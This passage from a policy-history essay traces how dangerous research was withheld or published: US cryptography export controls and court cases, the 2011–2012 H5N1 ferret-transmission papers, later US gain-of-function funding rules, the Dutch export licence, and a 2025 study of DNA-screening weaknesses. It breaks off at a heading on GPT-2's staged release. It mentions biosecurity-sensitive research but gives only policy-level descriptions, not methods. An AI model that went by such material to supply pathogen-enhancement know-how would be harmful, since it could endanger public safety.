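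The limit also weakened security inside the United States, because computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and a stronger version for Americans was expensive to produce and drew attention to the weakness of the export version. The NSA rejected this argument in written answers to a journalist, which he published as Abernathy (1992), *The NSA Papers*. The agency said that it knew of no American firm that the export rules had prevented from making or using encryption at home, and that it approved over 90 per cent of the licence applications that the State Department referred to it. But that figure leaves out products that companies weakened before applying or never tried to export, which matter most to Diffie and Landau's argument.

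The idea behind Meyer's letter also survived in the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule, which treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A conversation with a foreign student could therefore require a licence. Published information was mostly exempt, but when the department took over regulation of most encryption exports in 1996, it did not extend that exemption to encryption software in electronic form.

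### PGP, Bernstein and Junger

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and the government then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book. It maintained that it could control electronic source code but did not claim the same power over printed code.

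Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He wanted to publish his encryption program's source code online and argued that requiring a licence violated his freedom of speech. The district court agreed that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result two to one, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion with too few procedural safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After the rules changed in 2000, the government got the case declared moot.

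Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly functional and only incidentally expresses ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. However, it did not strike down the export controls. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules, and noted that national security might still justify some restrictions.

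### Did the courts or the market change the rules?

The government relaxed its rules in stages. When control of most encryption exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, many of the State Department's staff moved too. For the next two years companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that allowed keys to be recovered. In September 1998 the government freed 56-bit products more generally, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had found a DES key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

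The decisive change came on 14 January 2000, when key length stopped being a major consideration in export controls. Companies could export widely sold "retail" products after a single government review, meant to take no more than 30 days. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the government. Sales to foreign governments and exports of equipment for large communications networks remained under tighter control.

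Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to bring this about. Walling, Parker and Wood warned the Commerce Department in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (1981) that American firms would lose ground to foreign competitors. They recommended controlling only leading-edge products that were significantly better than foreign ones, and leaving scientific talks and papers alone. The internet later made strong encryption essential to a much larger industry. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction, and in September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. When the European Union dropped its internal controls in June 2000, the United States matched the move within weeks.

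The lawsuits may explain why the new rules treated source code leniently. The government's legal position was weakest there, and Diffie and Landau believe the government feared a defeat in the Supreme Court. But the lawsuits' free-speech arguments had little to do with licences for finished retail products, which mattered most to industry. The only surviving appeals ruling, in Junger's case, came after the government had already relaxed the rules.

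The First Amendment had probably mattered more twenty years earlier, before any court had ruled. The Justice Department's opinion and the prospect of a constitutional fight made it risky for the NSA to require review of papers. The study group's voluntary plan avoided that fight.

### Why cryptographers publish their ciphers

The norm that emerged from this period was to trust ciphers that had survived published attacks. The idea dates back to at least 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. An enemy who captures one cipher machine learns the design of every machine like it, but the users can quickly change the key.

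There is also a statistical reason to publish ciphers. Nobody can prove that most practical ciphers are secure, so the best evidence is that capable people have tried to break them and failed. Suppose a cipher has a flaw and each analyst independently has a 5 per cent chance of spotting it. Ten employees of the designer will all miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10), while a hundred outsiders will all miss it only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95^100). As in the unilateralist's curse, a single success is enough, but here it helps everyone who would otherwise have relied on the cipher. In 1982 Adi Shamir, another of RSA's inventors, broke a public-key cipher that Merkle and Hellman had published in 1978, while RSA survived the same scrutiny.

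The calculation assumes that outsiders look and report what they find. It also allows that an organisation with enough good analysts might do as well in secret. The history of DES supports both sides. NSA experts suggested changes to IBM's design that appear to have strengthened it against a kind of attack few people outside the agency knew about. But the NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Outsiders who knew only that the agency had been involved could not tell whether it had helped or harmed them.

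During the 1990s, publishing cryptography also became a political cause. Many programmers came to see it as a way to defend privacy and free speech against the state, and printed forbidden code on T-shirts. The technical argument supports publishing a cipher's design, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to buy strong encryption or whether the police should be able to read messages.

In 1993 the U.S. government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack. Federal agencies were to hold copies of the keys. Almost all the written comments opposed the proposal. The government published Skipjack in 1998, which answered the technical complaint about secrecy but not the objection to the government's holding the keys.

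The government eventually adopted the technical norm of public review without accepting the politics. In its 1992 answers, the NSA defended a proposed standard for digital signatures partly on the grounds that some of the standard's numbers were open to "public examination". In 1997 the government invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a successor to DES. Fifteen teams published designs and attacked one another's, and a Belgian design won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA approved it for classified information in 2003.

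### Which practices outlived their reasons?

The NSA's original case for secrecy was already weak on the first part of the test for drift, which is whether others could soon reproduce the result. Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified information, and British government cryptographers had secretly discovered much the same thing a few years earlier, so a third group could have found it too.

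The second part is whether something protective would happen in the time gained. The NSA valued the time itself, because it could keep gathering intelligence for as long as foreign governments used weak ciphers. This is a coherent reason for delay, but it doesn't establish when the delay should end. Publication did less damage than the agency had feared. Inman later recalled that strong systems became available but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them, so foreign traffic stayed readable for longer than he had expected.

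The export controls are a clearer case of drift. Officials classed cryptography as a munition when nearly all its users were military, and they kept it in that class long after banks and software companies needed it too. The munitions law did not require them to consider whether cryptography was available abroad, so they could keep refusing export licences without checking whether the refusals kept it from anyone. Diffie and Landau describe how the public rationale also changed, as officials who had been protecting foreign intelligence gathering began to talk about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. But police and intelligence agencies need different things, and the intelligence agencies lost interest in defending the proposals as they moved towards court-ordered access to individual messages.

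Publishing new ciphers still passes the test, because an attack on a cipher that nobody uses yet does no harm and warns people not to adopt it. Publishing an attack on a widely used cipher is riskier, because replacing the cipher can take years and an attacker needs only the paper. Cryptographers who publish such attacks at once are following a habit that made sense for new designs. The weaknesses found in 2026 are in ciphers already in wide use.

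## How were the H5N1 papers held back and then published?

In biology, the best-known recommendation to withhold results came from scientists, whereas university cryptographers had defended publication against a government agency that wanted secrecy. In November 2011 the NSABB, whose members were mostly researchers, urged two journals to leave the experimental details out of papers on H5N1 influenza, or bird flu. Four months later it recommended publishing both papers.

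### Asilomar, anthrax and the 1918 virus

At Asilomar in 1975, scientists agreed to continue their pause on some recombinant DNA experiments and to require stricter containment for others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), their statement became the starting point for rules at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Asilomar dealt with which experiments to do and how to do them safely, but gave little guidance on what to do with a finished paper that might help someone cause harm.

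That question became urgent in late 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Some people called for limits on publishing research that terrorists could use, and many scientists feared government censorship. In 2003 a group of journal editors promised to screen manuscripts for their potential use in weapons and to reject them if necessary. The government was considering its own requirements, so the promise was partly a response to what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure. The practice did not spread far. Of the 155 life-science journals that replied to a later survey, described in Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on dual-use papers, and one editor had reviewed such papers without having heard the term.

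The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, after scientific societies called for researchers to regulate themselves with the help of an expert board. The NSABB could only give advice, and it could examine a project only when the government asked. "Most of what we've done is to push back against harsher regulations," its acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012). In the same article, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said the board was a way of pretending that oversight existed.

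The board faced its first test in 2005, when it reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed more than 20 million people after the First World War. It recommended publishing them in full, with added text on the benefits to public health. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, note that it decided quickly and without much public debate. Keim later wished the board had taken longer, because the decision might have shaped policy. In the same year, the Department of Health and Human Services asked another journal not to publish a paper on the vulnerability of the American milk supply to poisoning. The journal published it anyway. By 2011, editors had seen alarming papers appear in print and knew they could refuse a government request.

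### The recommendation to redact

H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. It rarely does so and hardly ever passes from one person to another, but of the 615 human cases the WHO had confirmed by February 2013, 364 (59 per cent) were fatal. The true fatality rate may be lower, since people with mild infections may never see a doctor.

Health officials wanted to know whether H5N1 could start to spread easily between people, and the NIH paid for research on the question. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. An expert who helped the NIH set its research priorities in 2006 recalled that the group paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that dual-use concerns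 "didn't really surface".

Those concerns surfaced when the papers were nearly ready to print. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the NSABB, writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and alerted the health department, which turned to the board. On 12 October 2011, eight members began receiving copies by courier, with orders to destroy them after the review. The full board spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The department accepted this advice and announced it on 20 December.

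Keim explained the board's reasons to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012). If the virus began to spread between people and remained as deadly, it could cause a severe pandemic, so the board judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". His article *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) adds that, after hearing from experts on influenza and public health, the board considered the potential harm more important than the benefits of the research. The argument depends more on the severity of the worst outcome than on its likelihood, which nobody had a good way to estimate.

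Another member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, at first thought redaction was a slippery slope but came to believe that others could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher also on the board, emphasised that publication could not be undone. The board also worried that more laboratories would take up the work and that one of them might have an accident, though the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) describes this as a secondary concern. In its published explanation, the board argued that redaction would keep most of the benefit, because governments could prepare for a pandemic once they knew that H5N1 might spread between mammals.

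Every voting member opposed full publication, but Keim told the senators that the board chose redaction by a split vote. He did not say what the members outside the majority preferred.

### The case for full publication

The strongest practical argument for publishing the details was that they could help influenza surveillance. Laboratories in many countries test viruses from sick birds and people, and they could learn from the two papers which warning signs to look for. The findings might also help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile. H5N1 was still circulating in Eurasia, so a pandemic strain could arise naturally, and the laboratories closest to the outbreaks had the most use for the information.

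A minority of the board doubted that this benefit would come soon. Wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones had, and surveillance teams that focused on the published warning signs might miss others. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. These are good reasons to discount the immediate benefit, but they matter less for research on vaccines and on how influenza evolves, which could use the details over many years.

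The other argument was that redaction would keep most scientists from checking the experiments, and some feared that censoring these papers would make it easier to censor others. Casadevall had supported redaction, but as editor of the journal *mBio* he also published arguments against it. In *The H5N1 manuscript redaction controversy*, Casadevall and Shenk (2012) invited readers to join a debate that included Keim's defence of the board and the virologist Vincent Racaniello's essay "Science should be in the public domain".

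Secrecy could also damage the framework for sharing influenza viruses that the WHO's member states had agreed on in May 2011, after years of negotiation. Under the framework, countries where dangerous strains appear supply samples, and those who receive the samples share the benefits of the research. If the United States decided who could read the results, some countries might stop sending viruses. The board had intended scientists with a legitimate need to get the details, but redaction seemed like a refusal to share to officials in countries such as Indonesia.

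### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible among mammals and on work with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They maintained that their research was safe and important, and said they were pausing to allow time for public discussion (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

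Keim called this "an Asilomar moment", and the board had made the same comparison in its published explanation. But the board had discussed a moratorium on communicating results, whereas the researchers, like those of 1974, stopped doing experiments. Stopping experiments could not settle what should happen to two papers whose experiments were already finished, and the journals held those back separately. The researchers extended their moratorium and ended it in January 2013, although scientists and governments still disagreed about the right controls. The earlier scientists had agreed on guidelines in 1975 before ending their moratorium.

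On 16 and 17 February, the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. In their report, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers because public-health laboratories needed the information urgently. They favored publishing the papers in full after a review of laboratory safety and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

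Most of them were academic influenza researchers with a professional interest in publication, but their practical objections to redaction were strong. They pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the removed details. Casadevall had supported redaction because the work was easy to repeat, but if experts could repeat it without those details, redaction would stop only less skilled people.

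### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The board had recommended redaction assuming that the government would find a way to give the details to those who needed them. *Science* would cooperate only if there was a "written, transparent plan" for giving the information to all responsible scientists who requested it. *Nature* reserved judgement until it knew how access would work. The government began looking for a system only after endorsing redaction. Steinbruner's group had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system. Steinbruner said he had told the board this, to no effect. Keim replied that designing the system was "not our job".

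Under NSDD-189, President Reagan's 1985 directive, the government's only ready alternative to open publication was classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical here because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified setting. The United States also had no power to classify research Fouchier had done in the Netherlands.

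Export controls were another obstacle. American rules exempt fundamental research only if scientists ordinarily publish and share it and the government has not required a security review before publication. Details that the authors withheld on security grounds might therefore lose the exemption, and sharing them with a foreign laboratory or colleague could then require a licence. The Dutch government invoked European export-control law over Fouchier's paper.

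Freedom-of-information laws created the opposite problem, because a foreign government laboratory that received the details in confidence might have to release them to anyone who asked. In March the NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that these laws and the export rules made it impossible to set up selective access quickly.

Someone would also have had to decide who qualified, and to keep the details secret after distributing them. If 100 laboratories received them and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent. With ten laboratories it would be about 10 per cent, but ten could not monitor bird flu across Asia, Africa and Europe.

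Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to run such a system. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records only that in March officials were still exploring the options and had not found one that worked. It called the existing choice "binary": researchers could publish openly, or the government could severely restrict distribution, for example by classifying the work. Yet the board's own 2007 tools had listed access on a "need to know" basis as an option, though it still existed only on paper when the board recommended it.

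### The votes of March 2012

The board met again at the NIH on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised manuscripts in silence for two hours, then heard from the authors. They also received unpublished findings about the virus in the wild and a classified briefing from intelligence officials. During the meeting the government released a new policy for reviewing dual-use research at an earlier stage.

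All 18 voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. But the majority said Fouchier should not add any information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

The health department accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government carried out its own review. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned an independent assessment, which also favored full publication. The editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details from any paper or sharing them only with selected readers.

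### What changed the board's mind?

The board said it reversed itself because it had learned more. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, and that the findings were more useful for surveillance than they had realised. Fouchier had explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die from it. Kawaoka also attributed the reversal to a better understanding of what his work meant for public health. Some of this information was new only to the board, because the authors already knew their own results in the autumn.

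Berns was blunter: "The truth is that they found out they couldn't make redaction work". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought the government should never have funded the studies, agreed that the decision was practical. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012) that he thought much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

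The votes suggest that the lack of a mechanism for sharing details selectively doesn't fully explain the board's change of position. Neither paper could be shared that way, yet the board was unanimous about Kawaoka's and divided over Fouchier's. Members agreed that Kawaoka's virus was less dangerous, so they were evidently still judging the risk of each paper. In November, the board had found that the harm of full publication outweighed the benefits. Members who still believed this in March should have voted against publication, since the only choices were to publish everything or nothing. The twelve who voted to publish Fouchier's paper had presumably come to think either that publishing it was less dangerous or that withholding it would be more harmful.

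Keim testified that the classified briefing left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that not publishing would probably have undesirable political consequences. The second point was unrelated to how dangerous the virus was, so a member could have voted to publish because of it while fearing the virus as much as before.

The lack of a mechanism for controlled access still mattered, because it ruled out the option many members liked best. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012), Keim and several others said after the vote that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. New information probably made full publication acceptable to the majority, but some of them would have chosen redaction again if it had been possible.

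Some of the dissenters were not reassured by the new information. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, saw no data that convinced him the virus was less dangerous, and said he had too little time to assess findings that had not been peer-reviewed. Osterholm complained in a letter to the NIH that the agency had arranged one-sided presentations to favor publication. The NIH, which had funded both studies and managed the board, denied this. According to CIDRAP's *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012), Keim conceded at the Senate hearing that the list of speakers was biased towards scientists with an interest in publishing, but he thought the board had handled the matter well. He also told the senators that the split vote showed the board still saw great potential for misuse in such experiments.

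## What did biology keep from the H5N1 decision?

After the H5N1 dispute, *Nature*'s editors gave up on redaction. American officials concluded that it was too late to intervene once a manuscript was finished, so they began to review experiments before funding them. The government could only advise a journal, but it could refuse a grant without censoring anyone. Like the people Shevlane studied in AI, the officials began with what they could control in practice.

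### From the journal to the grant

The H5N1 dispute gave official force to a template that already existed. The first of the new policies, issued on 29 March 2012, did not deal with the two disputed papers. Epstein describes it as a revival of the NSABB's 2007 proposal to review dual-use research in general, which had gone almost five years without an official answer. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes a 2003 report from the US National Academies whose seven "experiments of concern" are similar to the policy's list of seven worrying effects.

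Later policies changed what triggers a review, who decides, or both.

| Policy | What triggers review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to spread | The funding agency |
| Institutional policy, September 2014 | The same test | The researcher's institution, with the funding agency |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air | The White House stopped the money; agency heads could make urgent exceptions |
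| Review framework, 2017 | Work expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | The health department, above the funding agency |
| Combined policy, May 2024 | A broader version of the 2012 test, plus any work expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the agency; a department-level panel for the pandemic category |
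| Executive order, May 2025 | Work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible | The White House ordered a halt; agencies identified the projects |
| Policy of July 2026 | Work with any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | The funding agency, advised by a single federal review body; the clearest cases get no funding |

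The health department also wrote a framework for H5N1 alone in February 2013, which Epstein considers the model for the later rules on pandemic pathogens. It required a decision above the level of the funding agency. To be funded, every project had to meet a set of conditions, including that the virus could arise through natural evolution and that the researchers would share their results broadly. Fourteen months earlier, the same department had asked two journals to leave out details. The 2017 guidance softened the sharing condition, requiring researchers to communicate their results "responsibly".

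The reason for controlling research changed in 2014. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild influenza culture with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a deliberately enhanced pathogen, but they led the White House to pause funding that October. In 2011 the NSABB had mainly feared that someone would misuse a paper, whereas the pause was a response to accidents. Redaction can't prevent accidents, because the experiment has already taken place. Reviewing grants is much better suited to preventing them, so officials had a reason to change their practice. As a result, they spent the next decade arguing mostly about which experiments to allow and rarely about what to publish.

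According to Epstein, the health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years under the 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the uncontroversial part of a third and rejected the fourth. But when other researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create pathogens covered by the framework. Either many of them misunderstood the framework's definition or most of the relevant research escaped review.

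The 2024 policy merged the earlier ones and covered more studies, though the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than the government's first proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give it an A minus. Epstein was less pleased because the policy dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without that requirement, researchers could argue that basic knowledge might one day prove valuable enough to justify creating a new danger.

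This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", and two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the agency's version of the 2024 rules. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June, as the University of Maine told its researchers, the agency terminated projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

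The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. Work that might have such an outcome goes to the new review body, which should advise the funding agency within 90 days. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and they or their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for breaking the rules.

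The policy gives journals only a small, voluntary role. It suggests that they "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. A funded project's safety plan may also require the researchers to alert a journal before they submit a paper.

Agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review panels. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH set its requirements. The rules for privately funded research remain mostly advisory, but any institution that takes federal life-science money must now look for dangerous work that others fund and report it every year.

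### Do lists of agents replace judgement?

In 2016, the NSABB proposed a definition based on the properties of the resulting pathogen, and the pandemic rules of 2017 and 2024 both used one. The 2026 policy is therefore only partly a shift from a "list-based" approach to a "risk-based" one, although both the policy and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describe it that way.

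A list of agents is limited to what people feared when they wrote it. Within six months of issuing its H5N1 framework, the health department had to extend it to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China. The 2012 list of 15 agents included no coronavirus. A list also names what a scientist starts with, but the danger lies in what the experiment produces. Epstein therefore calls the 2016 definition a significant advance.

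Officials still had to use judgement under the 2012 list. When work involved both a listed agent and a listed effect, they reviewed it and decided whether it was really of concern. But the list removed any obligation to think about other agents, so researchers working on those could comply fully without asking how someone might misuse the results.

The best defence of lists is that people can tell in advance whether a rule applies to them. Some researchers objected to rules about what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, saying that if they knew the result they would not need the experiment. Epstein replies that any review of future work has to anticipate something. To make the phrase clearer, the 2024 policy defined it to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".

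Events since 2025 have strengthened the case for lists. The executive order's definition had no list of agents and hardly any threshold of severity. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under the earlier framework, officials sent four proposals for departmental review in seven years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts proposals reviewed and the other counts projects paused. But neither framework used a list, so most of the difference must come from where each set its threshold and how officials applied it.

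The 2026 wording may not help much. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome gets no funding, while work that "could potentially" have that outcome may go ahead after review, and a cautious university will find it hard to tell the two apart. Lipsitch said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objected in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories would impede work on infectious disease and future outbreaks.

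A sensible compromise would use a list to guarantee review of the known dangers and a functional test to catch the rest. The 2024 policy came close to this but required more paperwork. COGR, an association of research institutions, pointed out that the policy covered projects that had previously been exempt because they used only small amounts of a toxin. The NIH abandoned the policy one day after it took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

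### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had not funded Fouchier's study, so it could not use a grant to control his paper. Many officials wanted to stop publication altogether, but according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), export control was their only legal tool. European rules against the spread of weapons required a licence to send certain technical information abroad, and the paper was going to *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government became the first in Europe to demand an export licence for a scientific manuscript.

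The export rules exempted basic scientific research. Fouchier said that his work qualified, though at other times he had described it as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. A Dutch official said that the exemption did not apply. Fouchier vowed in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that his group would never apply for a permit to publish, because "We do not want to create a precedent here". He risked up to six years in prison if he published without one. Later that month he applied under protest, and the government granted the permit.

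Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need a licence too. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, but only because Fouchier had complied and the hospital already had its licence, which left it with nothing to sue over. The court did not decide whether the work counted as basic research or whether the government could demand a licence at all.

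Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the requirement still stood. To challenge it, a scientist would have to go to court before applying or after a refusal. Researchers therefore still faced a restriction whose legality the Dutch courts had left undecided.

Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of Dual-Use Research Under the Export Authorisation Process*, asks whether trade controls are suitable for overseeing publication. They seem a poor fit, because crossing a border triggers them, and that has little to do with how dangerous the information is. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers anywhere might see it within minutes. The academy proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a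 project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014 and left the matter to its export-control and biosecurity offices.

### How often do journals withhold anything?

The few available counts suggest that journals rarely single out papers for security review. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review after the editors' agreement of 2003. Editors at the Nature group flagged 28 of the 74,000 biology papers submitted between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none on security grounds. Holtcamp describes a survey of 155 journals in which only 5.8 per cent had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years.

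These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If editors rejected one flagged paper in ten, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting none out of 28 (0.9^28). More importantly, the publishers' figures all predate the H5N1 decision, so they can't show whether it changed anything. The evidence from the years since is mostly general description. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* found in 2018 that editors had "almost always" published in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety and often with an editorial on the scientific value of the work. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that editors had persuaded authors to remove or modify details "on several occasions". Such changes are hard to detect because readers rarely learn what an earlier draft contained.

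Rappert gives several reasons why reviewers find so little. They look at one paper at a time, and each usually adds little to what is already known. They take the benefits of research for granted, but somebody has to demonstrate the risks. Few scientists know much about the people who might misuse their work.

Some scientists also hold back before any journal is involved. In a 2007 survey of American life scientists, nearly one in six said that fear of bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or how they communicated their research. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be much lower, though probably still far above the rate at which journals flagged papers.

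### Three papers after H5N1

In 2013, researchers in California reported what they believed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, for which no treatment existed. They consulted several federal agencies, and the journal agreed to publish the report without the genetic sequence. According to Rappert, the researchers meant to withhold the sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin.

This redaction differed from the H5N1 proposal because the authors tied the delay to a protective step, so everyone knew what would end it. The sequence has since become public, and tests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that an existing antitoxin neutralises the toxin. The reason for withholding the sequence was therefore weaker than the authors had thought. Other laboratories might have discovered this sooner with access to the sequence, so redaction can delay useful findings even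 when the people who choose it are careful.

Canadian scientists made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, and *PLOS ONE* published their paper in January 2018 after its dual-use committee had reviewed it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* groups the case with the papers on the 1918 virus, H5N1 and another bird flu, H7N1. In all of them, the editors, committees or outside advisers eventually favored publication.

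American grant rules would not have stopped the horsepox work, because a private company paid for it, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents. This left the journal as the last body able to withhold anything. The scientists had already announced what they had done, so rejecting the paper would have kept back only the details. Control over grants doesn't reach privately or foreign-funded work, so the decision falls to journals, which have mostly chosen to publish.

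The third paper revived the option that the NSABB had wanted in 2011. In October 2025 *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues on weaknesses in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and decides who may see them. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, and vets applicants more closely for the more hazardous tiers.

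No agency would run such a system in 2012. Microsoft and IBBIS agreed on theirs before publication, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep it going. A private body also avoids some of the obstacles the NIH faced, since freedom-of-information laws generally do not apply to it.

The researchers also had a stronger case for a delay. Before the paper came out, they told the DNA suppliers and makers of screening software about the weaknesses and helped them install improvements. This coordinated disclosure worked because a small number of companies could apply the remedy quickly. The H5N1 researchers had no equivalent group to warn, because the laboratories that needed their details were spread across the world and had no patch to install.

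The arrangement depends on trust in IBBIS, which has no public mandate to decide which scientists have a legitimate need. It is also voluntary, so authors who prefer to publish everything can still look for a journal that will let them.

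## How did the staged release of GPT-2 work, and who followed it?

In 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, decided to withhold most of GPT-2, a model it had just built. AI research had no equivalent of the government board that could at least ask two journals to hold back a paper in 2011. Other groups could build the same model, so OpenAI had to hope they would follow its example. Shevlane interviewed people who did and people who refused, which makes this the best-documented release decision in AI.

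### What OpenAI withheld, and why

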